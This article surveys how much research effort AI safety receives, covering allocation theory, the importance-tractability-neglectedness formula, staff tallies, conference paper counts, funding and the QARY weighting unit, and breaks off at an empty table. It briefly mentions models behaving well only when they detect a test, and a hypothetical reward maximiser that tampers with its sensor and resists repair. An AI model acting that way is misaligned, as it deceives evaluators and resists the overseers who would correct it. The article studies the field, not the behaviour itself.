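# Does AI Safety Get Enough Research Effort for Its Importance?

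## What does it mean to give AI safety enough research effort?

AI safety research is research meant to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities, governments and charities fund it. Since the mid-2010s, some philosophers, donors and computer scientists have argued that the world does far too little of it. Others reply that the field has grown, that much useful work is done under other names, or that the effort goes to the wrong topics. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many people do the work, and partly about what would count as enough.

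### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Safety research in this sense includes work on keeping a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon, as well as alignment, the effort to get a system to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, classifies research by its purpose, counting work as capability research if it aims at stronger models or better ways of building them, and as safety research if it aims to make the resulting models less dangerous.

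One safety problem is how to test whether a model will do dangerous things before a company releases it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass, and its developers would learn almost nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. So researchers look for tests that a model cannot recognise, or for ways to tell from its internal workings whether it is treating a situation as a test.

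The example also shows why progress in safety is hard to see. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety research has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. The 0.1 percent of cases where a system fails are therefore the ones that matter for a safety claim, even though 99.9 percent would be an excellent result on a test of ability.

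Some research addresses both safety and capability, such as work to stop a system from failing when its input contains random noise. Any count of safety researchers therefore depends on how much of this overlapping work it includes.

Much of the argument for more effort rests on existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or drastically and permanently reduce what that life could achieve. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the others, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in a good form and later ruins its prospects. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could therefore count as an existential risk even if it killed nobody.

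Bostrom calculates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives lie ahead if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. On this view, cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He assumes for simplicity that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it. People who differ on that assumption can disagree about AI safety even if they agree on the facts about AI.

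### The condition for an optimal allocation

Every researcher, dollar and chip that goes to AI safety could be used for something else, so whether safety gets enough depends on what those resources could achieve elsewhere. High stakes alone don't determine how many researchers to hire. An allocation is optimal when one more unit of resources would bring the same benefit in safety research as in its best other use, so that moving a unit in either direction would gain nothing.

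In symbols, let a society have a fixed total of resources $T$ and give $x$ of it to AI safety. Let $B_S(x)$ be the benefit of the safety research and $B_O(T-x)$ the benefit of the rest in its best other uses. If each further unit does a little less good than the one before, the sum of the two benefits is greatest at the amount $x^*$ for which

$$B_S'(x^*) = B_O'(T - x^*)$$

where the prime marks the marginal return, the benefit of the next unit. When the left side is the larger, safety gets too little, and when the right side is the larger, it gets too much.

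The best other use depends on who is deciding. For a charitable foundation, it may be fighting malaria. For an AI company, it is another use of its own chips, which can train a stronger model, make the current one safer or serve paying customers. Gan's reference case is a company that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. Extra computing power for safety must come out of one of the two larger shares. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which also hurts customers somewhat but gives safety researchers more time before each new capability appears. The right side of the equation has to include such side effects, because capability research that adds to the danger is worth less than its commercial value.

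To illustrate the condition, suppose a common disease kills 100,000 people a year and has 10,000 researchers studying it, while a rare disease kills 10,000 a year and has 100. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers on either disease would prevent a tenth of its deaths, with each new researcher contributing equally.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 100,000 | 10,000 |
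| Researchers now | 10,000 | 100 |
| Deaths prevented by doubling the researchers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths prevented per added researcher | 1 | 10 |

The common disease is ten times worse, but the next researcher does ten times as much good on the rare one. Even so, only some researchers should switch. If each doubling of a disease's researchers keeps preventing the same number of deaths from that disease, the next researcher does equal good on either one once the common disease has ten times as many researchers as the rare one. Of the 10,100 researchers, about 9,180 would then study the common disease and 920 the rare one, which means about 820 would switch.

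### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls AI safety underfunded may mean that the total effort, $x$, is below the best level, $x^*$. Whether the next unit of effort is worth its cost is a narrower question, and the answers can differ. A field may be far too small and still have little use for another million dollars this year, because there is nobody trained to hire. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) described a similar situation, in which several new academic centres had won grants but slow hiring threatened to hold down their spending. Past work may also have been valuable on average without the next unit being worth its cost, since the earliest researchers may have picked the easiest problems.

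The right total amount of research effort can also go to the wrong topics. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on how charities choose causes, gives an example from animal welfare. Of 76 British animal charities in a Wikipedia list, it counts four that appeared to focus on factory farming, which it considers by far the most important near-term issue in the area. If new money for such a field were split the way current funding is, it would mostly fund more of the same work.

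Whether research effort is enough also depends on its timing. Research can come too early, and concern machines nobody ends up building, or too late, when the important systems are already in use. Holden Karnofsky took both possibilities seriously in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He gave at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had, but he also thought it quite plausible that the change was more than a century away, in which case work on its risks "could easily be futile". Topics and timing are linked in practice. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history built on 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to trail the other by years.

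### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can read a marginal return off a dial. The usual approach is to break it into parts that are easier to guess. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, devised the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turned it into a formula. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice.) The parts are importance, tractability and neglectedness, though 80,000 Hours prefers "scale" and "solvability" for the first two:

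$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources might remove between 10 and 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem, but only another 1 percent from a hard one. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one extra unit of resources represents, which is larger when fewer resources are already committed. Multiplying the three terms cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra unit of resources.

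Solving one percentage point of the common disease saves 1,000 lives. Each 1 percent increase in staff solves a tenth of a point, and one more person increases staff by 0.01 percent, so that person saves one life. For the rare disease, solving a point saves only 100 lives and a 1 percent increase in staff again solves a tenth of a point, but one more person increases staff by 1 percent and so saves ten lives.

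In a PBS interview, Bostrom suggested judging a problem by its size and by how much difference you can make to it on the margin. The factors multiply, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. 80,000 Hours observes that ageing is a vast problem on which few people work directly, but that many scientists avoid it because they believe it is very hard. Neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. AI safety may meet that condition because, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI developers bear only some of the consequences of the risks they create.

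In the formula, importance and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem. An advocate who measures importance by all the harm AI might do, but neglectedness by the handful of people who study extinction risk from AI, will get a figure that is far too high.

*Against neglectedness* raises two deeper objections to the formula. It argues that the middle terms add no information because they cancel, and that the formula requires dividing by zero when nobody has yet worked on a problem. The first objection is right about the algebra but overlooks the formula's purpose, which is to replace one impossible guess with several that are only difficult. The second is fair but hardly applies to AI safety, which already has researchers.

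The essay's point about "clustered value" is harder to dismiss. Some problems yield almost no benefit until they are fully solved, as with a vaccine that either works or does not. Extra work on such a problem looks worthless at nearly every stage, even when the whole programme is worthwhile, so neglect is no guide to where effort should go. The essay suggests that AI safety could be such a problem, if any departure from a perfect design might be fatal. But some safety work is probably useful before the whole problem is solved, since a test that catches one dangerous model before release has already done some good. Even if only a full solution would help, nobody knows how much work it would take, so each extra year of research can still raise the chance of finishing in time. How quickly returns fall as effort grows remains an empirical question.

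### Why a headcount is not enough

The neglectedness term needs a figure for existing effort, usually a count of researchers, papers or dollars, but all three are flawed measures. Spending depends on salaries as well as effort. AI Impacts noted that when a researcher moved from a poorly funded non-profit to a company such as OpenAI, the cost of their work rose about tenfold, though the work might not have changed much. Counting researchers is no better if they differ greatly in what they achieve, and 80,000 Hours puts the impact of the top performers in a field at 10 to 100 times that of the median. Counting papers has the same problem, because papers vary at least as much.

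Headcounts are now harder to interpret because a researcher with capable AI assistants can do more in a year than one without. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects such help to speed up both kinds of research, but warns that safety may gain less because its progress is harder to measure. Equal numbers of researchers on each side could therefore make quite different amounts of progress.

The largest uncertainty is how much people who never describe their work as AI safety contribute to it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. The essay counted only the share of their work that overlapped with the control of very advanced systems, and treated that share as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. Even so, it estimated that academia's contribution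 was of about the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's.

The result depends heavily on how much academic work counts as relevant. After the 80 percent discount, 100,000 academics are equivalent to 200 dedicated researchers if 1 percent of their work is relevant, and to 2,000 if 10 percent is. One commenter on the essay thought the discount was far too mild because alignment needs focused attention, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70 percent of the work when each piece was weighted by its value. The author agreed that such weights would be better than headcounts, though headcounts were easy to collect.

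This is the case for quality-adjusted research effort, which is research labour weighted by the researcher's role and ability and by how much the work bears on the problem. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed a unit for it, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). Even a perfect adjustment would show only how much effort there is. Whether that is enough still depends on what another unit of effort would achieve in AI safety and elsewhere.

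### Where the claim of neglect came from

The claim dates from a time when the field was tiny. AI Impacts added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. By 2016 it was perhaps $6.6 million, spread over more than 50 organisations. Google DeepMind's technical team, probably the second largest, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

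*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2016 remark by Bostrom, who described driving into a city past one company building after another, including perhaps one where people were planning a publicity campaign for a razor blade. He said any one of those buildings had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety, a sum he called "less than a pittance". The comparison was plausible. At $100,000 per employee, a safety budget of $6.6 million would pay for 66 people, and many office buildings hold more than that. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe.

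In the same period, Karnofsky told donors that he rated the importance of AI risk as extremely high and its neglectedness as high. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because he thought the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day. He gave a hypothetical example of a technical problem, in which a program that learns by maximising a reward might one day tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to repair it.

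That picture is now out of date, because both the field and the technology have grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (one is one person working full time for a year), up from 400 in 2022, counting technical and non-technical work together. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson relied on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, which leaves out most of the people counted in the 1,100.

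## How much research effort goes into AI safety now?

The figure of about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) comes from a list of organisations with an estimate for each. Other people have counted papers or added up grants. One count of AI safety papers is about 24 times as large as another, mostly because the counters chose to include different things.

### People at safety organisations

The estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) comes from a September 2025 analysis of the field's growth. Its author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn entries and publications. The author called these estimates intuitive guesses. The technical list has 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, or 620 excluding organisations that had closed. The non-technical list has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. These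 totals round to 600 and 500, compared with the same author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

Of the 645 technical FTEs, 122 are at organisations that specialise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another 100 are at three organisations that mainly test what models can do. Only 11 people are at organisations working on "AI control", which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. The split is crude because each organisation gets a single category, so all 40 of the people listed for Anthropic fall under interpretability.

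Many of the 500 non-technical people don't do research. The 500 include 79 people at advocacy organisations, 50 at the European AI Office, which helps implement the European Union's AI law, and 15 at the funder Coefficient Giving. A count of researchers alone would therefore include the 600 technical people and only some of the 500.

An exponential curve best fits the growth of technical AI safety research. On that curve, the number of organisations grows by 24 percent a year and the number of staff by 21 percent, so the staff doubles about every 3.6 years. Non-technical AI safety work grew by roughly 30 percent a year, with a jump around 2023.

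The 21 percent growth rate is probably too low. The author drew the curve by assuming that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. AI Impacts found the equivalent of only three or four there in 2016. Overcounting early staff makes later growth look slower. The rise from 300 to 600 works out at 26 percent a year, but some of it came from a more thorough search.

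One reader noticed that the new analysis lists more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version listed fewer than 50 for that year. The reader argued that if each update adds people whom earlier counts missed, today's count may also be too low, and the true number is perhaps 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. This argument overstates the likely undercount, because the assumption of constant staffing explains part of the revision, but some undercount is plausible.

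Some entries in the list are too low and others are too high. The list has 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a researcher put the number at 18. It has 50 technical people at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100. The list overcounts by including Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work bore on the governance of very powerful AI.

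The larger omission is people who do safety work but aren't labelled as safety researchers, such as an academic who splits the week between alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. The author accepted this criticism and agreed that the number measures only people at AI safety organisations. The list also includes only one technical group in China, a team of ten at Peking University.

The tally is now more than a year old. Another year of 21 percent growth would have taken the technical field from 600 to about 730 people by September 2026. Some organisations are growing much faster. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI and had 25 people in the tally, is roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

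### Papers at the three main conferences

Counting papers includes many of the people whom a list of organisations leaves out. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, collected all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

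The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 to 999, but the conferences also grew about fourfold, so the share is a fairer measure of how far the field's interests have shifted. More than two-fifths of the safety papers date from 2026.

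The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subtopics.

| Subtopic | Papers | Share | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | Finding out what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | Training models to follow human intentions |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | Keeping models reliable when someone tampers with their inputs |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | Attacking models to find their weaknesses |
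| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | Blocking harmful requests and answers |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | Helping people supervise systems abler than themselves |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | Watching models in use for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | Studying what goes wrong when AI systems interact |
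| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | Studying models that hide what they are doing |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | Rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | Limiting the harm a hostile model could do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% | Predicting AI progress and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | Building models with a known flaw in order to study it |
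| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% | Preventing biological harm that AI makes easier |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% | Asking whether AI systems have interests that matter |

The first six subtopics account for 89 percent of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring has grown from almost nothing.

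Even the subtopics with the fewest papers have people working on them. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities make up 2.4 percent of the papers, but the three testing organisations employ about 16 percent of the people in the technical tally, probably because such organisations mostly publish reports. The dataset leaves out reports, preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears, and policy researchers have little reason to submit to a machine-learning conference. The team regards the numbers as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, which is narrower than the size of the field.

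The sorting is imperfect because titles and abstracts show how authors framed their work, which may differ from what they did. The line between safety and neighbouring topics is also blurred. These rules put a paper on why chatbots make up facts under truthfulness, but someone else might well count it as safety. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning on each paper, so anyone who disagrees can redo the count.

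The team then searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16 percent. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the share to about 17 percent. These organisations and funders back more papers every year, but most of the growth comes from researchers with no visible connection to them.

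So people outside the 1,100 probably wrote most recent safety papers. But multiplying the 600 technical FTEs by six would not give a reliable total, because the staff of safety organisations do much work that never reaches a conference, and many of the outside authors may have written one safety paper in a year spent on other things. The model scored each paper for how central safety is to it. The team did not score papers for how much they bear on existential risk, because it found that language models were poor at judging this and human judges sometimes disagreed.

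The same search found that few funders supported the papers that do have a link. Coefficient Giving appears under its old name in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

### A much wider count of articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. These were 21 percent of the world total, which was therefore roughly 56,000. China had 6,772 articles, or 12 percent, and Germany and the United Kingdom had about 2,500 each.

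The observatory's count is higher than the conference count partly because it covers the research literature at large, including thousands of journals and smaller conferences. The three conferences accepted about 56,000 papers on all subjects from 2019 to 2026, almost exactly the number that the observatory counted on safety alone.

The rest is mostly due to different definitions of AI safety. The observatory's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. That makes sense if AI safety includes the reliability of driver-assistance systems and industrial machines. The conference classifier, by contrast, had separate classes for reliability and for fairness, so its safety class excluded much that a broad definition would include.

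The two counts also cover different years. The observatory's figures stop at 2024, before the two busiest years, which produced most of the conference papers. This makes the gap more striking, because the conference count is smaller even though it includes those two years.

The definition of AI safety affects the field's measured growth as much as its measured size. On the observatory's measure, American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, or about 11 percent a year, while Chinese output grew by 365 percent and Indian output by 1,481 percent. All of these increases are smaller than the 25-fold rise in safety's share of conference papers. Research on making AI reliable is an old, large subject that is growing steadily in America and quickly in Asia. Research on the misbehaviour of the most advanced models was tiny in 2019 and has grown very rapidly since. People who disagree about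 the field's size may be talking about these two different subjects.

American articles had 48 citations on average, Chinese ones 36 and Indian ones 13. The American share is 21 percent of the full set of articles and 30 percent of a smaller set of about 5,500 heavily cited ones. China's share rises from 12 to 16 percent between the two sets, and India's falls from 4 to 2 percent. Citations are a rough guide to quality and favour older papers, but they suggest that the fastest growth in article numbers has not brought equal growth in influence.

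### China

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, keeps a narrower count of technical papers from China on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it found nearly 15 such papers a month over the preceding six months and named 11 research groups that had written a substantial part of them. The papers covered subjects such as ways to make a language model forget dangerous knowledge and tests for whether a model seeks power.

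The organisation published a new edition in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the monthly count reached 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The number of key groups rose to 28, including 20 at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to about one paper in ten. The April figure covers a single month, which may be unusual, and the 2024 figure was a six-month average, but output has clearly grown severalfold in about two years.

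The amount of AI safety research depends heavily on the definition, as two counts of Chinese articles from nearly the same period show. The observatory, which defines AI safety broadly, counted 6,772 articles over six years, an average of 94 a month. Output grew so fast that the monthly number in 2024 must have been well above that average. Concordia AI, which counted only articles about frontier models, found about 15 a month in late 2023 and early 2024. The broad definition therefore gives at least six times as many articles as the narrow one.

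Papers are a poor guide to jobs or money in China. Nick Corvino wrote in October 2026 that Chinese safety researchers outside established institutions had "basically no money". The statistics can't confirm or refute this. EconoTimes reported that Chinese charitable donations to scientific research came to 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, but nobody has published how much of that, if any, went to AI safety.

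### Philanthropic money

Private donors pay for most of the research at independent safety organisations, and one donor, Coefficient Giving, is far larger than the rest. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

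A few very large grants account for much of the jump. The funder made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on AI control, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Twelve days after first speaking with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

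These are commitments, which will be spent later. If Redwood and Epoch spend their grants evenly, only about $58 million of the $138 million will pay for work in the first year. Some of the growth also comes from more money per researcher. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can attract the best people, so a threefold rise in commitments will buy less than three times as much labour. The funder also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

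A digest from summer 2026 covers the donors more broadly. Its figures are best guesses based on public statements, and it counts some money twice because one fund gives to another.

| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
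| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less reliable. The Longview estimate assumes the fund will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The table's $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own figure of $351 million because the compiler added up all the public grants from two broader funds.

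A broad label can make funding for AI safety research look larger than it is, as the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme shows. Zaremba, who heads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was completing more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers defences against biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the third area is clearly AI safety research, though parts of the first two may qualify. Zaremba gave no breakdown, so the share that pays for research on AI models is unknown.

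The budgets of research institutes are a poor way to fill the gaps, because their income comes largely from donors whose giving is already counted. FAR.AI, a research institute with about 15 people in the 2025 tally, announced more than $30 million in commitments for that year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

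### Government money

Government institutes spend less than the largest donor. The British AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and researches how to make them safe, has £66 million a year. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control, has more than £27 million to give, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of that.

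The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for work on AI in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for the centre. NIST (2026) puts the centre's budget at $11.0 million and has asked Congress for $28.0 million in 2027. NIST says the extra money would speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so even the full $28 million would be an unreliable measure of safety research.

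The larger public contribution is probably general research funding, which nobody has added up. Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles in the observatory's count are universities or public academies, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. Salaries, scholarships and ordinary science grants support their professors and doctoral students. Little of that money is labelled as AI safety funding, and none of the totals above includes it. Dividing philanthropic dollars by the number of safety papers therefore gives a meaningless cost per paper.

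AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is also missing. Their publications, their staff and the computing power they set aside need to be discussed separately.

### Past, pledged and projected sums

Press reports often give much larger numbers than these annual budgets. The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has traced the funding of organisations that warn of existential risk from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that, by her count, a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce that risk. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX. Her October 2026 map of this funding shows a total of $2.879 billion.

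Such totals show who pays for the field. Weiss-Blatt was interested in influence, and she documented hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. To estimate research effort from her totals, one would have to subtract the money for campaigning and spread the rest over the years it covers.

The distinction between research and advocacy matters more as political spending grows. In October 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on the donations flowing into the American elections. Campaign money may change the law in ways that reduce the danger, but it doesn't pay for experiments. A donor can reasonably count both campaign donations and research funding as spending on AI safety, but an estimate of how many people are looking for ways to control AI systems has to leave the election money out.

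Projected sums are larger. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends a year. The projection covers giving to every cause and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic has since done. Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These pledges are for charity in general, and the shares may fall in value before anyone sells them.

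Zaremba also wrote that the OpenAI Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in the years ahead, but this covers medical research as well as AI resilience. If even 5 percent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the donors in the digest expect to give in 2026. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has committed to that share.

### The measures side by side

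Funding for AI safety has recently grown much faster than the number of people working on it. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and are set to nearly triple in 2026, while technical staff had been growing by roughly 21 to 26 percent a year. Some of the gap will close gradually as the new grants turn into jobs. Headcounts and papers are therefore a better guide to current work than grants, which are an early sign of what organisations will try to do over the next two or three years.

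| Measure | Figure | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally of organisations, September 2025 | About 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs | Staff of organisations known for AI safety, including advocates and regulators | Most academics, most Chinese groups, and people who do safety work under another name |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | 2,328 papers; 8.3% of those accepted in 2026 | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that a language model judged to be about safety | Reports, preprints and blog posts; NeurIPS 2026; differences in importance |
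| Emerging Technology Observatory, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 articles | English-language research in a broad sense of AI safety | Work in other languages and everything since 2024 |
| Concordia AI, April 2026 | 57 papers in a month | Chinese technical papers on the most advanced models | Safety work on other kinds of AI; jobs and funding |
| Coefficient Giving | $351M in 2025; over $1B expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, some for several years | Other donors, and the year in which grantees spend the money |
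| Digest of funders, summer 2026 | About $550M in 2025; $1.8B expected in 2026 | Estimated giving by the main donors, with some double counting | Companies' own spending, government budgets and ordinary science grants |
| British AI Security Institute | £66M a year | The whole budget of the institute | Safety research at British universities |
| American CAISI, from NIST | $11.0M in 2026; $28.0M requested for 2027 | Testing and standards, along with the promotion of American AI | Federal science grants to universities |
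| Weiss-Blatt's totals | Over $1B in 2025; $2.879B in October 2026 | Donors' money behind organisations concerned with existential risk, advocacy among them | Any separate figure for a year's research |

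## How can research effort be adjusted for quality?

A count of 600 technical researchers gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as a leading professor. The Center for AI Safety weights them differently using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which it used in 2023 to compare programmes that bring people into the field. Weighting the whole field is harder because relevant academic work that isn't labelled AI safety also needs a weight.

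### How the QARY works

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as a year (2,000 hours) of research by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community, working now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other research counts for more or less, according to its weights. Each weight is an exchange rate, so if the Center would give up ten hours of an engineer's research for one hour of an otherwise similar scientist's, the engineer's weight is 0.1.

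The Center gives a research scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or a doctoral student 0.1. A laboratory with one professor, five scientists, ten engineers and ten doctoral students has 26 members but counts as 17 scientists, with the professor accounting for 10.

Relevance varies even more. The Center rates research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research on keeping models from seeking power as 100 times as relevant. It gives a zero to topics it considers barely relevant to safety.

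To find the QARYs from one person's career, the Center multiplies the weights together at each moment and adds up the results over 60 years:

$$\text{QARYs} = e \, a \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, s(t)\, d(t)\; dt$$

Here $e$ is the weight for the person's role and $a$ is the weight for their ability. Inside the integral, $h$ is the fraction of a full working year spent on research, $r$ is the relevance of the topic, $p$ is the person's productivity relative to their peak, $s$ is the chance that they still work in AI, and $d$ is a discount for later research. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with the programme minus the number without it.

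The Center's introductory example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, and a research career would start in two years and last 58. The programme leads the students to adversarial robustness, with a relevance of 1. Without it they would choose a topic with a relevance of 0. To keep the sums easy, everyone has average ability and stays at peak productivity, nobody leaves AI, and later research counts in full. Each student then yields

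$$0.02 \times 1 \times 58 \times 1 = 1.16 \text{ QARYs}$$

and ten students yield 11.6. Dividing by the cost of $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The Center's actual estimates drop these simplifications. The most important change is that they discount the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The Center applied the method to four student programmes and three events for working researchers. For comparison, it estimated what it would get by paying a talented scientist or doctoral student to work on trojans.

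| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
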